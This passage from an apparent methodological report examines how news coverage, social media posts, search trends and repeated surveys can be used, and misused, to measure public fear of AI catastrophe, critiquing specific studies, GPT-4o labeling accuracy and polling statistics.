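Copies are another problem, because outlets reprint articles from news agencies and from each other. Of the 15,539 articles that Ryazanov and colleagues first retrieved, 4,827 were complete or near-complete duplicates. Some came from the team's overlapping searches, but others were reprints, often under a new headline. Copies can distort a trend because outlets may reprint dramatic stories more often than other stories. Suppose a database holds 100 different articles on AI, 10 of them about catastrophe. If 40 more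 sites reprint one of those 10, the catastrophe share rises from 10% to 36%.

A researcher studying what readers encounter should keep every copy of a story, since each copy reaches an audience, but one studying how many writers raised the fear should count the story once.

Many matches also have little to do with AI. Ryazanov and colleagues dropped another 4,525 articles that mentioned AI only elsewhere on the web page, not in the body of the text. *Setting the AI Agenda*, a Swedish study, searched opinion pages from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 articles that mentioned AI, but a closer reading showed that only 74 were about it. One of the rejected articles argued for linking military and civilian research and mentioned AI only as an example. Such passing mentions tend to multiply when a technology becomes fashionable, so they can lower the share of "AI news" that discusses catastrophe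 even when the articles that are about AI stay the same.

Paywalls and dead links can remove even more articles. This happened in two large studies by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, both of which used GDELT to find English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* covers 27 countries, and *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers six. The table shows how many articles remained after each step.

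| Articles remaining | *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* | Allaham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Links that matched a keyword | 1,218,058 | 921,057 |
| From outlets on a Media Cloud list of news sites | 235,636 | 178,172 |
| From outlets with a usable political rating | 163,314 | no such step |
| Text successfully downloaded | 42,853 | 31,252 |
| Describes at least one negative effect of AI | 16,312 | 12,385 |

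The researchers could download only 26% of the remaining articles in the larger study and 18% in the smaller one. Losses like these can create a false trend, because links stop working over time. If a researcher can download 40% of this year's articles but only 20% of those from five years ago, a constant number of warnings will appear to have doubled. The share of articles that contain warnings is less vulnerable than the count, provided the missing articles resemble the rest. But if a newspaper that often warns about AI puts up a paywall halfway through the period, its later articles will be missing and the share will fall.

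The researchers took most of the search terms in the two studies from the New York Times, which writes "A.I." with periods, and the printed lists contain "A.I." but not "AI". Unless GDELT treats the two spellings alike, the searches would miss articles that use "AI" and none of the listed terms.

### Existential risk in the news of 27 countries

Across the 27 countries, 7.24% of the articles that described a harm or risk from AI mentioned an existential one, such as human extinction or losing control of AI in a way that leads to war. Half of these articles mentioned societal risks such as job losses and election manipulation, and a third mentioned legal ones such as privacy violations and discrimination. Only environmental risks, at 1.86%, were mentioned less often than existential ones.

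The 7.24% also depends on the choice of total. It corresponds to about 1,180 articles, which are about 2.8% of all 42,853 downloaded articles. A reader who saw both percentages without their totals could easily think that coverage of existential risk had declined.

As the previous section noted, the share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%. It was 6.7% in North America and lowest in Africa. But the regional labels are misleading because the study covers only news in English. About 87% of the downloaded European articles came from the United Kingdom and Ireland, and 92% of the Middle Eastern ones came from Israel. The figures provide almost no information about what French, Turkish or Arabic speakers read in their own languages.

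Coverage also varied with the outlet's politics. Worldwide, existential risk came up in 9.1% of articles from outlets that the website Media Bias Fact Check rates as right-biased, compared with 6.8% from left-biased ones. In right-biased outlets in Australia and New Zealand, existential risk came up in 23.1% of articles and societal risks in 61.5%. But according to the study, this group contained very few articles. The percentages are what 3 and 8 articles out of 13 would give, so the figure for existential risk may rest on only three articles.

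Allaham and colleagues used a different list of risks, with no separate category for existential risk. Extinction falls under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", along with unreliable chatbots, systems that nobody can explain, and the welfare of AI systems. This category came up in 21.4% of the Israeli articles on AI's harms, 20.1% of the American, 18.9% of the British, 18.4% of the South African, 14.8% of the Indian and 14.4% of the Australian. Treating the category as a measure of catastrophe would make the subject seem nearly three times as common as in the 27-country study, though both studies drew on much the same kind of news.

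Among the American articles in this category, left-biased outlets mostly wrote about systems that perform poorly, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break, while right-biased outlets concentrated on AI that could cause mass harm or extinction. The two groups could therefore have the same percentage in this category while describing quite different fears.

Allaham and colleagues found that the differences between countries were larger than chance would easily produce. But their test assumed that articles were independent, and a few outlets supplied most of the articles in some countries. The Jerusalem Post accounts for 71% of the Israeli sample and the Daily Maverick for 72% of the South African one. Two websites, Hot Air and NewsBusters, supplied about half of the articles from right-biased American outlets. The differences between countries or political camps may therefore reflect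 the choices of a few editors.

Some studies could not have detected fear of catastrophe. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, searched 3,098 articles from the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo for words related to four risks: surveillance, biased data, cyberattacks and disinformation. They concluded that coverage had become more critical over time. An article that warned only of human extinction would have counted as mentioning none of the four risks. One journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of the articles, so a change in his interests could noticeably affect a trend.

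Neither of the 2025 studies reports a trend in coverage of existential risk, because both combine nearly three years of news into one sample and give only the overall share. Splitting the same data by month could show whether the share rose in 2023 and whether it stayed up.

### How well language models label the news

Both studies relied mainly on GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to read the articles. It classified each article by whether it described an effect of AI, summarized every negative effect in one sentence, and assigned each summary to a category of risk. Having people do this for tens of thousands of articles would be too expensive, so the value of the results depends largely on the accuracy of the model's labels.

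For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, two of the researchers labeled 1,060 of the summaries themselves. They agreed almost perfectly, with a score of 0.97 where 1 is complete agreement, and judged that 38 summaries described existential risks. GPT-4o found 36 of the 38 (a recall of 0.95) but added 12 that didn't belong (a precision of 0.75), for a total of 48. If it made errors at the same rate throughout, the true worldwide share would be about 5.7% rather than 7.24%.

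The model was much worse at identifying summaries that described no negative effect. Of the 97 summaries the researchers put in this group, GPT-4o classified only 5 the same way and gave nearly all the others some kind of risk label. Overdetecting risk is a serious fault in a tool for measuring alarm, although here it affected other categories more than the existential one.

The instructions printed in the appendix also define existential threats oddly, as problems of unequal access, fairness, accountability and transparency, in almost the same words as the category for ethical issues. GPT-4o still identified 36 of the 38 existential cases. Either the appendix contains a copying mistake, or GPT-4o's labels were based on the category's name rather than its definition. If they were based on the name, researchers can't assume that a carefully worded definition, such as one that separates human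 extinction from losing control of a single robot, will affect the labels.

GPT-4o did better with the shorter list of risks that Allaham and colleagues used. On 300 summaries that they had labeled by hand, its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.90, compared with 0.60 in the 27-country study. Its score for the category that includes extinction was 1.00. Broad categories are easier to apply, but this one also includes chatbot errors, so even perfect labels are of little use for tracking fear of catastrophe.

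In both studies, the people checking the model worked from its summaries, so the category scores don't show what the summaries left out. Allaham and colleagues tested this separately by comparing 50 articles with their summaries, and found problems in two. That is reassuring for harms in general, but a sample of 50 would probably include only three or four articles that mention existential risk.

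*Setting the AI Agenda* tested Gemma, a smaller model from Google, and found its risk labels unreliable, so the researchers read the 74 articles themselves. They divided the articles among three readers, but the paper reports no measure of agreement between them. Human labels are not always a firm standard either. The two people who judged sentences about danger for Ryazanov and colleagues agreed only a little more than 75% of the time.

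Newer language models would probably do better than GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. But if a researcher labels the articles from 2022 to 2024 with one model and later articles with another, the switch itself can cause a jump in the trend. It is safer to relabel the whole series with the new model and have people check a sample from every year, because journalists' vocabulary changes and a model may label one year's articles more accurately than another's.

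### The wave of extinction stories in spring 2023

Three events brought AI catastrophe into the headlines in the spring of 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and more than a thousand people signed it. In early May, newspapers reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google and was warning about the dangers of AI. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety released a statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Hundreds of executives and researchers signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

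Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched Nexis on June 8, 2023, and found more than 2,000 English-language articles since 2005 that contained "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". About 200 of them came from British newspapers, the earliest from 2007, an average of only about twelve a year.

Nerlich says the discussion exploded in 2023, but the published totals don't separate the spring from earlier months, so readers can't tell how large the increase was. In the chart of all English-language articles, the rise begins around 2017, long before ChatGPT. Nerlich also gives no total for AI news, so readers can't tell whether existential risk took up a growing share of it.

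Searching for "existential risk" probably made the wave of coverage look smaller than it was. The Center for AI Safety's statement uses the phrase "risk of extinction" instead, so an article could quote the whole statement and still not match the search unless the journalist added "existential risk". A count that also included "extinction", "existential threat" and "wipe out humanity" would have caught more of the coverage, but also more irrelevant articles, such as those about endangered animals that mention AI in passing.

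The dates of these events are better evidence about news than about public feeling. Journalists report what is new, and a letter with famous signatures is new even if its signers have been worried for years. In the British articles that Nerlich read, Nick Bostrom, Elon Musk and the astronomer Martin Rees discuss the danger throughout the previous decade.

The statement was also short enough to fit easily into a news story. According to CJR's *Q&A* (2023), the signatories kept it to 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times that they had not wanted to push for a long menu of interventions. The articles that followed are good evidence that the campaign reached the press, but weak evidence that the public had become more afraid.

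NewsWhip's *The narratives shaping Artificial Intelligence discourse in 2023* (2023) reports that the New York Times article on Hinton's departure drew more than 88,000 engagements and caused the year's biggest spike in public interest up to that point. But people can engage with an article because it frightens them, they admire Hinton or they think the warning is silly.

Coverage can also change what people care about. *Setting the AI Agenda* cites Swedish research by Shehata and Strömbäck, who found that the public came to see issues as more important over time when traditional news media covered them more. They found no such effect for issues that received little coverage. The wave of articles in 2023 may therefore have made some people more worried, rather than reflecting worry they already had. Only surveys from before and after the wave can show whether this happened.

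Researchers can at least separate a brief burst of news from a lasting change by counting articles weekly instead of yearly. Suppose that newspapers normally print 20 articles a week on AI catastrophe. After a public statement they print 300, 150, 60 and 25 in successive weeks, then return to 20. The year's total is 1,495 instead of the usual 1,040, so a yearly chart would show a rise of 44%, even though coverage returned to normal after about a month. Researchers can also remove every article that mentions the letter, the statement or Hinton. If the remaining articles also increased and stayed more common, journalists had started to raise the subject on their own.

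### Articles written by machines

Now that language models can write articles, an article is weaker evidence that a person chose to write about something. BuzzFeed announced in early 2023 that it would use ChatGPT to create content, according to CJR. Ryazanov and colleagues included BuzzFeed among the 18 sites they studied, so their dataset on ChatGPT's effect on the news could already include machine-written text.

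Machine-written articles can make a topic's share of the news look too low or too high. Suppose language models wrote 50,000 of the 150,000 articles in year B of the invented example. If those were all weather reports and sports results, people wrote all 450 catastrophe articles, which make up 0.45% of human-written news, compared with 0.3% of all news. If 250 of the 450 were instead machine-written versions of a few agency stories, people wrote only 200, or 0.2% of human-written news.

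Such rewritten stories are harder to remove than ordinary copies, because most programs that detect duplicates look for matching text and a language model can retell the same story in different words each time. A single scientist's warning could then appear as dozens of separate articles.

Books have the same problem. Michel and colleagues suggested counting the share of books that contain a phrase, but if someone used a language model to produce fifty novels about murderous robots, the novels would still count as fifty books.

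To correct for machine-written articles, a researcher would need to estimate their share separately for each outlet and year. A single overall figure wouldn't be enough, because a website that automates its sports results may still have reporters write about AI. Programs that detect machine-written text make mistakes, and their error rates may change as language models improve. Restricting the count to signed articles from outlets that disclose how they use AI would help, but would exclude many of the sites where people get their news.

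## Social media posts and search queries

Unlike newspaper articles, posts on Reddit or X (formerly Twitter) don't need an editor's approval, so anyone can publish one. But most social media users are seldom willing to speak in public, so posts may not reflect what ordinary people think about AI.

### Who posts

In the UK, 89% of adult internet users are on at least one social media platform, but only 49% of adult social media users post, share or comment, according to *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) by Ofcom, the communications regulator. The share who post, share or comment was 61% in 2024, but Ofcom has since changed its methods and calls the trend indicative, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Ofcom also found that 49% of adults worry that their posts could cause them problems later, up from 43% a year earlier, which gives them a reason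 to keep unpopular opinions about AI to themselves.

American figures are similar. *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 33% of social media users said they post at least daily. AllSides' *70% of U.S. social media users never or rarely post or share* (2021) summarizes a September 2020 Pew survey in which only 9% said they often post about political or social issues. The share who post about AI catastrophe is presumably much smaller.

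A small group of users also produces most posts. Gutelle (2024) reports Pew's finding that the most active 25% of TikTok users uploaded 98% of the videos. Pew Research Center's *Comparing highly active and less active tweeters* reports that the most active quarter of users produced the vast majority of tweets from American adults.

A large change in opinion can barely show up in posts if a minority of users write most of them. Suppose a quarter of users write 98% of posts and the other three-quarters write 2%. At first, 20% of each group worry about AI catastrophe, and 20% of each group's posts express that worry. Then both shares rise to 60% in the quieter group and stay at 20% in the active one. Half of all users are now worried, but the share of worried posts has risen only from 20% to 20.8%.

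Posting is more evenly spread in some forums. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) studied a Reddit forum about the chatbot and counted 89,346 people who had posted there, with an average of 1.53 posts each. Only 32 of them had posted more than 50 times, and about half of each day's posts came from people who had never posted there before. A small group therefore can't dominate the forum, but the people posting are largely different from one day to the next, and each had some particular reason to write that day.

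These limits are easy to forget when the sample is large. Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?* describes an analysis of hundreds of thousands of Reddit posts since 2022 and reports that the public remains largely divided over how far to trust the technology. The posts are good evidence that Reddit users who write about AI are divided, but we can't tell from them whether everyone else is too.

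### Catastrophe in the posts

Several recent studies have looked at what people on social media fear about AI. In most of them, catastrophe is a minor theme, even among people who joined a forum because they were worried about AI.

Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from 2023 to 2025 in two Reddit forums, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction. They used language models to help identify 14 themes and assign each post to the one that fit best. The theme that includes existential risk accounts for 12.3% of posts, slightly less than addiction and dependency at 14.9%. A separate program estimated the emotions in each post, and fear was concentrated in posts about autonomy, control and technical risk.

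The 12.3% depends heavily on the choice of forums. r/ChatbotAddiction is for people who struggle to stop using chatbots, so a sample with more posts from it would have had a larger share about addiction and a smaller share about extinction. The percentage also leaves out more than half of the posts Zhu and colleagues collected, since the 146 they list under the existential theme are 12.3% of only about 1,185. Half of American social media users told Pew Research Center in February 2025 that the platforms are important to them for finding others who share their views. A forum like r/AIDangers could therefore grow quickly because people who were already worried had found it.

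*What does Reddit actually talk about when it discusses AI*, an exploratory analysis on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, covered a wider range of posts. Its author used 40 search terms to collect posts from all over Reddit between January 29 and March 1, 2026, and kept 6,374. One program grouped posts with similar meanings into 23 clusters that the author could interpret. Another rated how negative each post was. The most negative clusters were about topics such as lost jobs, machine-made spam, misuse of AI in schools and broken trust in particular AI companies.

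A study of Reddit posts concluded that users care most about immediate problems with AI. That may be true, but negative tone is a poor measure of fear. A calm post arguing that AI will probably kill everyone can score close to neutral, while a furious complaint about spam scores as very negative. The search terms also influenced the mix of topics, since one of them was "AI replace jobs". The study covered only one month of posts, so it can't show whether any of these concerns is growing.

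Complaints about AI can come even from people who like it a great deal. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) cites a study of about 1,500 posts on X protesting OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o. Users were upset because they relied on the old model or had become attached to it. A program that tracks negative posts about AI would record their protest as a rise in hostility toward AI.

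*Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (Omeonga wa Kayembe, 2025) examined the titles and descriptions of 157 YouTube videos about AI and found recurring themes that included privacy, lost jobs and misinformation. But uploaders write titles to attract viewers, so a frightening title may only reflect a guess about what people will click on. Viewers' comments would be closer to public opinion, though only a minority of viewers write them.

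*From Paperclips to Bombs* tracked posts on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed existential risk from AI, and found a shift toward more tangible risks after ChatGPT's release. The shift continued on a smaller scale after GPT-4's release in March 2023, the same spring that newspapers began discussing extinction. Most posters wrote about both kinds of risk, so the shift didn't come from one group replacing another. They may well have been as afraid of extinction as before but had something new to discuss.

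None of these studies seems to compare its results with a survey of how worried people are. Without that comparison, if 12% of a forum's posts concern existential risk, the share of the public that fears it could be 2% or 40%.

Posts can have political effects even if they don't represent the public. In September 2026, posts on X about an AI apocalypse went viral, and Fortune (2026) reports that two safety researchers at Anthropic echoed the account. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". A researcher counting posts would see a huge spike that week, but only some of those posts would express alarm.

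### When the speakers change

The composition effect that distorts Google Books data also occurs on social media, where the mix of people changes rather than the mix of books. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, written by 1.6 million users in the nine weeks after its launch. The tweets became more critical over that time, mainly because the people who joined in later were more skeptical, rather than because early users changed their minds. People in technical jobs, such as programming, tended to tweet early and favorably, while people in writing jobs tended to arrive later and like ChatGPT less.

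Suppose 1,000 enthusiasts tweet in the first week, and 10% of them are critical. Two months later they are all still tweeting and their opinions haven't changed, but 1,000 newcomers have joined, 30% of whom are critical. The critical share has doubled to 20% even though nobody has changed their mind.

Rauchfleisch and colleagues could detect this because tweets carry usernames, so researchers can follow the same people over time, as in a survey panel. Researchers tracking fear of catastrophe could likewise plot long-standing users separately from newcomers. The long-standing users would still be an unusual group, since few people post about AI for years.

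Over longer periods, the population of a platform can change. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used national election surveys to measure who uses which platform. Between 2020 and 2024, posting on X swung by nearly 50 percentage points from Democrats to Republicans. Casual users drifted away from social media, and the most partisan users were also the most active. If supporters of the two parties write about AI differently, a measure of concern based on X posts would have shifted over these years even if no American had changed their view of AI.

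The platform can also alter the series. If a company changes its ranking to favor alarming posts, those posts will reach more readers, receive more replies and encourage imitation, so their number will grow even if concern has not. Moderators can reduce the count by telling members to put all discussion of AI risk in one weekly thread, which can turn fifty posts into one. Deleted posts can create a false rise, just as dead links can in news databases.

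Automated accounts are easier to deal with, provided the researcher counts accounts as well as posts. Suppose 1,000 users each post once a day and 50 of them express fear of AI. If someone then adds ten automated accounts that each post 20 warnings a day, the share of fearful posts rises from 5% to about 21%, but the share of fearful accounts rises only to about 6%. Counting accounts works less well against someone who runs thousands of them, especially now that a language model can give each one its own style.

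### Lost access to the data

Many data series were interrupted in 2023 because researchers could no longer collect the posts. In February, Twitter announced that it would end free access to its API, the interface through which programs download posts, and it later closed its free program for academics. The tweets that Rauchfleisch and colleagues studied end on February 1, 2023, just before free access closed. In May, Reddit cut off Pushshift, an archive that many academic studies had relied on, and in July it began to charge heavy users of its API. This was a bad time to lose data on fear of AI, because the extinction warnings came that spring.

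Researchers have regained some access to platform data. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to share data with qualified researchers, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. Reddit now seems easier to study, judging by how many of the 2026 analyses use it. But if a researcher builds a long series by joining tweets from before 2023 to later Reddit posts, any change at the join could come from the switch of platform.

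Smaller failures can have the same effect. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) compares how five sources, including news, Reddit and TikTok, describe language models and their uses in health. Its TikTok data stop in August 2024 because of an unresolved API error. The study plots each source separately, so readers can see the gap. A pooled line would have covered a different mix of sources after that date.

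### What a search measures

Someone who would never write about extinction in public may still search for it, because nobody else sees the search. Search data also cover far more people than the active minority on X.

A search shows that someone is curious, but not necessarily worried. Someone who types "AI extinction" may be frightened or may be researching an essay. People also tend to search when something is new to them. Suppose a million people hear an extinction warning on the same day, look it up once and stay worried for years. Searches would spike and fall back within days, so a chart of them would make lasting concern look like a brief scare.

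Google Trends, the usual source of search data, reports a term's share of all searches in a given place and period, rescaled so that the highest point on the chart is 100. It doesn't publish the number of searches. The figures come from a sample, so for rare phrases they can differ from one download to the next.

### An index of 20 search terms

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, combined 20 search terms into one monthly index of the American public's response to AI from 2014 to 2023. They wanted to see how it moved with the publication of AI patents. They first converted the searches for each term to z-scores, as Younes and Reips did with religious words. A technique called principal component analysis then chose a weight for each term:

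index for a month = sum over terms of (weight × z-score of the searches for the term)

The technique weights the terms so that a single number captures as much of their variation as possible, which was 58.8% here. A second set of weights, which the index leaves out, captured another 13.1% and separated the later surge in searches about generative AI and governance from earlier searches. Searches about governance are probably more closely related to worry than most of the others, so the index may have missed some of the most relevant change.

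The terms include "neural network", "self-driving car", "deepfake", "AI regulation" and "ChatGPT". None of them refers to extinction, catastrophe or losing control. The index rises when a student looks up neural networks for homework, or when someone types "ChatGPT" into Google just to open the website.

Rafe and Das compared the index with a Pew survey question about how much people had heard about AI. The correlation between the index and the share who had heard a lot was 0.57, which sounds respectable. But Pew's data provided only three points in time. The usual test for a correlation r from n points is

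t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²) = 0.57 × √1 / √(1 − 0.57²) ≈ 0.69

With three points, the test has one degree of freedom, and this value of t gives a p-value of about 0.61. If searches and awareness were unrelated, three points would still produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 61% of the time. To pass the conventional 5% threshold with three points, the correlation would have to exceed 0.997. A correlation of 0.57 would pass only with at least 13 points, and more if both series rise over time, since any two rising series are correlated.

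In an invented example, the index rises from 1 to 2 to 3, while the share of people who have heard a lot about AI rises from 20% to 34% and then falls to 28%. The correlation is 0.57, even though the two measures move in opposite directions in the second interval.

Even a near-perfect correlation would have linked searches only to awareness, not to worry. Rafe and Das called the comparison descriptive and noted that search data capture attention rather than attitudes. Later studies could still wrongly cite the 0.57 correlation as proof that searches track public opinion.

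### Did the extinction warnings raise public interest?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) use search data to argue that campaigners should talk less about extinction. They write that there is little strong evidence that well-known warnings, such as the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, increased public interest in regulating AI. They support this with three Google Trends charts of worldwide searches from August 2021 to September 2025.

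The first chart shows searches for "AI extinction" alone. They grew unevenly from a very low base and peaked in late May 2023, when the statement came out. So the warning made some people curious about extinction. The second chart adds "AI suicide", which rose sharply when newspapers reported that people had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. The third adds "AI regulation", which stayed near zero until the suicide stories of August 2025.

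The line is near zero partly because all the terms in a chart share one scale, set by the tallest peak. Suppose searches for "AI suicide" peak at 300 per million, while searches for "AI regulation" triple from 2 to 6 per million after a warning. Google Trends would show "AI suicide" peaking at 100 and "AI regulation" rising from 1 to 2, an increase almost nobody would notice.

The phrase "AI regulation" is also a narrow measure of public demand for regulation. People who want the government to control AI have little reason to type it into a search engine. They might look up a bill by name or sign a petition, and most of the world would search in another language. Searches for "AI extinction" are also an imprecise measure of concern. They had a second, smaller peak in August 2025, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to the suicide stories. If they are right, news about a different danger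 can raise searches for extinction, so a rise in those searches doesn't necessarily mean that fear of extinction is growing.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are "illustrative but limited" evidence of how much the public prioritizes an issue. Their experiment is better evidence for their advice. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last. The method only ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked ones may still move some people to act. It also measures willingness to act, which can be low even among people who are very afraid.

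In polls, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and this figure has reportedly held steady. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely rare over much the same period, so anyone judging public concern by those searches would have concluded that hardly anybody was worried.

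## What repeated surveys show about fear of AI

To check a text measure against public concern, a researcher needs a survey that has asked the same question several times. The main American series on fear of extinction from AI comes from the polling company YouGov, which asks how concerned people are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race".

YouGov (2023) first asked 20,810 adults the question on April 3, 2023, shortly after the open letter calling for a pause in AI training. Of these, 19% were very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 23% not very concerned and 17% not concerned at all, while 13% weren't sure. YouGov asked another 1,000 people a few days later and repeated the question that November (YouGov, 2023). *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* (Nanji) reports the 2024 result, and the later results come from YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026).

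| Dates | People | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | not given | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Concern fell by ten points and then rose almost to its earlier level. By September 2026, liberals and conservatives had also diverged. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports concern among 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives, compared with 42% and 45% in 2023. Unless moderates had become much less concerned, the national figure was higher than in 2023.

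In the other main series, Pew Research Center asks Americans about something milder, namely how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the results. The latest survey ran from June 22 to 28, 2026.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
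| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Pew's figure rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly moved since. It does not show the dip that YouGov found in late 2024. But Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

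A text measure that fell in 2024 and recovered later would therefore look valid next to YouGov's series and useless next to Pew's. YouGov's question is the better comparison for a count of catastrophe articles, because someone can be more concerned than excited about AI in schools or offices without thinking about extinction. A researcher should choose the survey question before looking at the trends, because one of several series will probably fit.

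### Was the fall in 2024 real?

The largest drop between neighboring YouGov polls was from 43% of 1,989 people to 36% of 1,110. If both had been simple random samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.43 × 0.57 / 1,989 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,110) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, about 3.6 points. A drop of seven points is almost four standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about once in 8,000 pairs of polls.

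This is too generous, because pollsters weight their samples. If a poll reaches too few young men, each young man who did answer counts for more. In YouGov's April 2026 survey the weights ran from 0.05 to 5, so one person's answer could count about a hundred times as much as another's. The result then depends more on a few people and varies more from sample to sample. When the average weight is 1, statisticians can approximate the increase in variance, called the design effect, from the standard deviation of the weights:

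design effect ≈ 1 + SD² = 1 + 0.809² ≈ 1.65

On this estimate, the 1,099 people in that survey provided about as much information as 664 people in a simple random sample. The same formula gives a design effect of 1.72 for an August 2025 YouGov survey (YouGov, 2025), and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports 1.68 for the center's own survey. So 1.7 is a reasonable guess for 2023 and 2024 as well.

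With a design effect of 1.7, the standard error grows by a factor of √1.7, to about 2.4 points, and the margin becomes 4.6 points. The drop still exceeds the margin, though chance would produce a difference this large in about one in 300 pairs of surveys. The design effect would have to be nearly 4 before the drop fell within the margin. The drop also exceeds the margin after allowing for rounding, since the unrounded difference is at least 5.5 points. The 37% in March 2025 is further evidence that the low figure wasn't a fluke.

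Most of the other changes are less certain. The rise from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025 only just exceeds its margin of error of about 5.3 points, assuming the March poll was about as large as the June one. The two-point rise from June 2025 to April 2026 and the one-point gap between April 2023 and April 2026 are both well within sampling error.

Differences between the surveys, as well as sampling error, could have moved the numbers. The November 2023 result comes from a one-day poll and the 2024 result from a survey that took a week. By 2026 the extinction question came thirtieth, after questions about deepfakes, conscious machines and deadly force. Earlier questions like these can put people in a darker mood.

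YouGov had tested for such effects in its second poll of April 2023. In the first poll, the extinction question came after one that quoted the open letter's fears of "profound risks". In the second, YouGov moved the question about the letter to the end, asked about eight other causes of extinction as well as AI, and let people say that extinction from AI was impossible. The result was again 46%. Question order therefore probably doesn't explain the later fall, although the changes could have canceled each other out.

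### The answer depends on the question

Each question in this table could pass for a measure of how afraid Americans are of an AI catastrophe.

| What people said | Dates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI is among the three most likely causes of human extinction | August 2025 | 16% |
| Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | February–March 2026 | 41% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | March–April 2026 | 45% |
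| Human extinction because of AI is likely | May–June 2026 | 27% |
| AI is one of my top two issues | May–June 2026 | 6% |
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% |

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73% thought AI could potentially threaten human survival. Comparing this with the 16% would make fear appear to have more than quadrupled in a year. Some of the gap between the 73% and YouGov's 45% may reflect a real increase after that summer's warnings about AI agents. But Quinnipiac's wording, "could potentially threaten", is easier to agree with than a question about AI ending the human race. YouGov also offered a "not sure" option, which 18% chose, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. If YouGov's unsure respondents had split like everyone else,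 its figure would have been 54%, so the missing option can explain about a third of the gap. Nobody can separate the effect of the wording from that of the summer's news.

Concern was four points lower, at 41%, when YouGov asked about "a technology" instead of AI. AI is a technology, so at least as many people should worry about the broader danger. The difference is within sampling error, but a much larger gap appeared in April 2023, when 43% were concerned about the human race ending at all and 66% about nuclear weapons ending it. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event to be more likely than a general one that includes it. Naming a cause in the question seems to prompt some people to worry about it.

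The 27% who thought extinction likely and the 6% who put AI among their top two issues come from the same poll of 3,008 registered voters, which The Argument, an American magazine, conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. According to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. The percentages are rounded too heavily to show that the two groups differ.

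People can care about an issue that is only third on their list, so "don't care" overstates the result. But the result is odd if people mean what they say about extinction. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. Another possibility is that "likely" is an easy answer to give to a question most people had never considered before the pollster asked.

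A poll for Yahoo supports the second explanation. YouGov interviewed 1,770 adults between October 23 and 27, 2025, and Android Central (2025) reports that most of them thought AI would destroy humanity one day. Yet 61% also thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". Since more than half gave the first answer, at least 11% must have given both. The two beliefs are compatible, because a fairly stupid system in charge of weapons could do terrible damage, but many of these people were probably agreeing with each statement without considering the other.

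The Yahoo result also shows how easily a false trend could arise. In October 2025, a majority expected AI to destroy humanity, and in June 2026, 27% of voters thought extinction likely. Someone who plotted these two points would see fear fall by about half, even though YouGov's own series was level or rising during those months.

### What can go wrong in a survey

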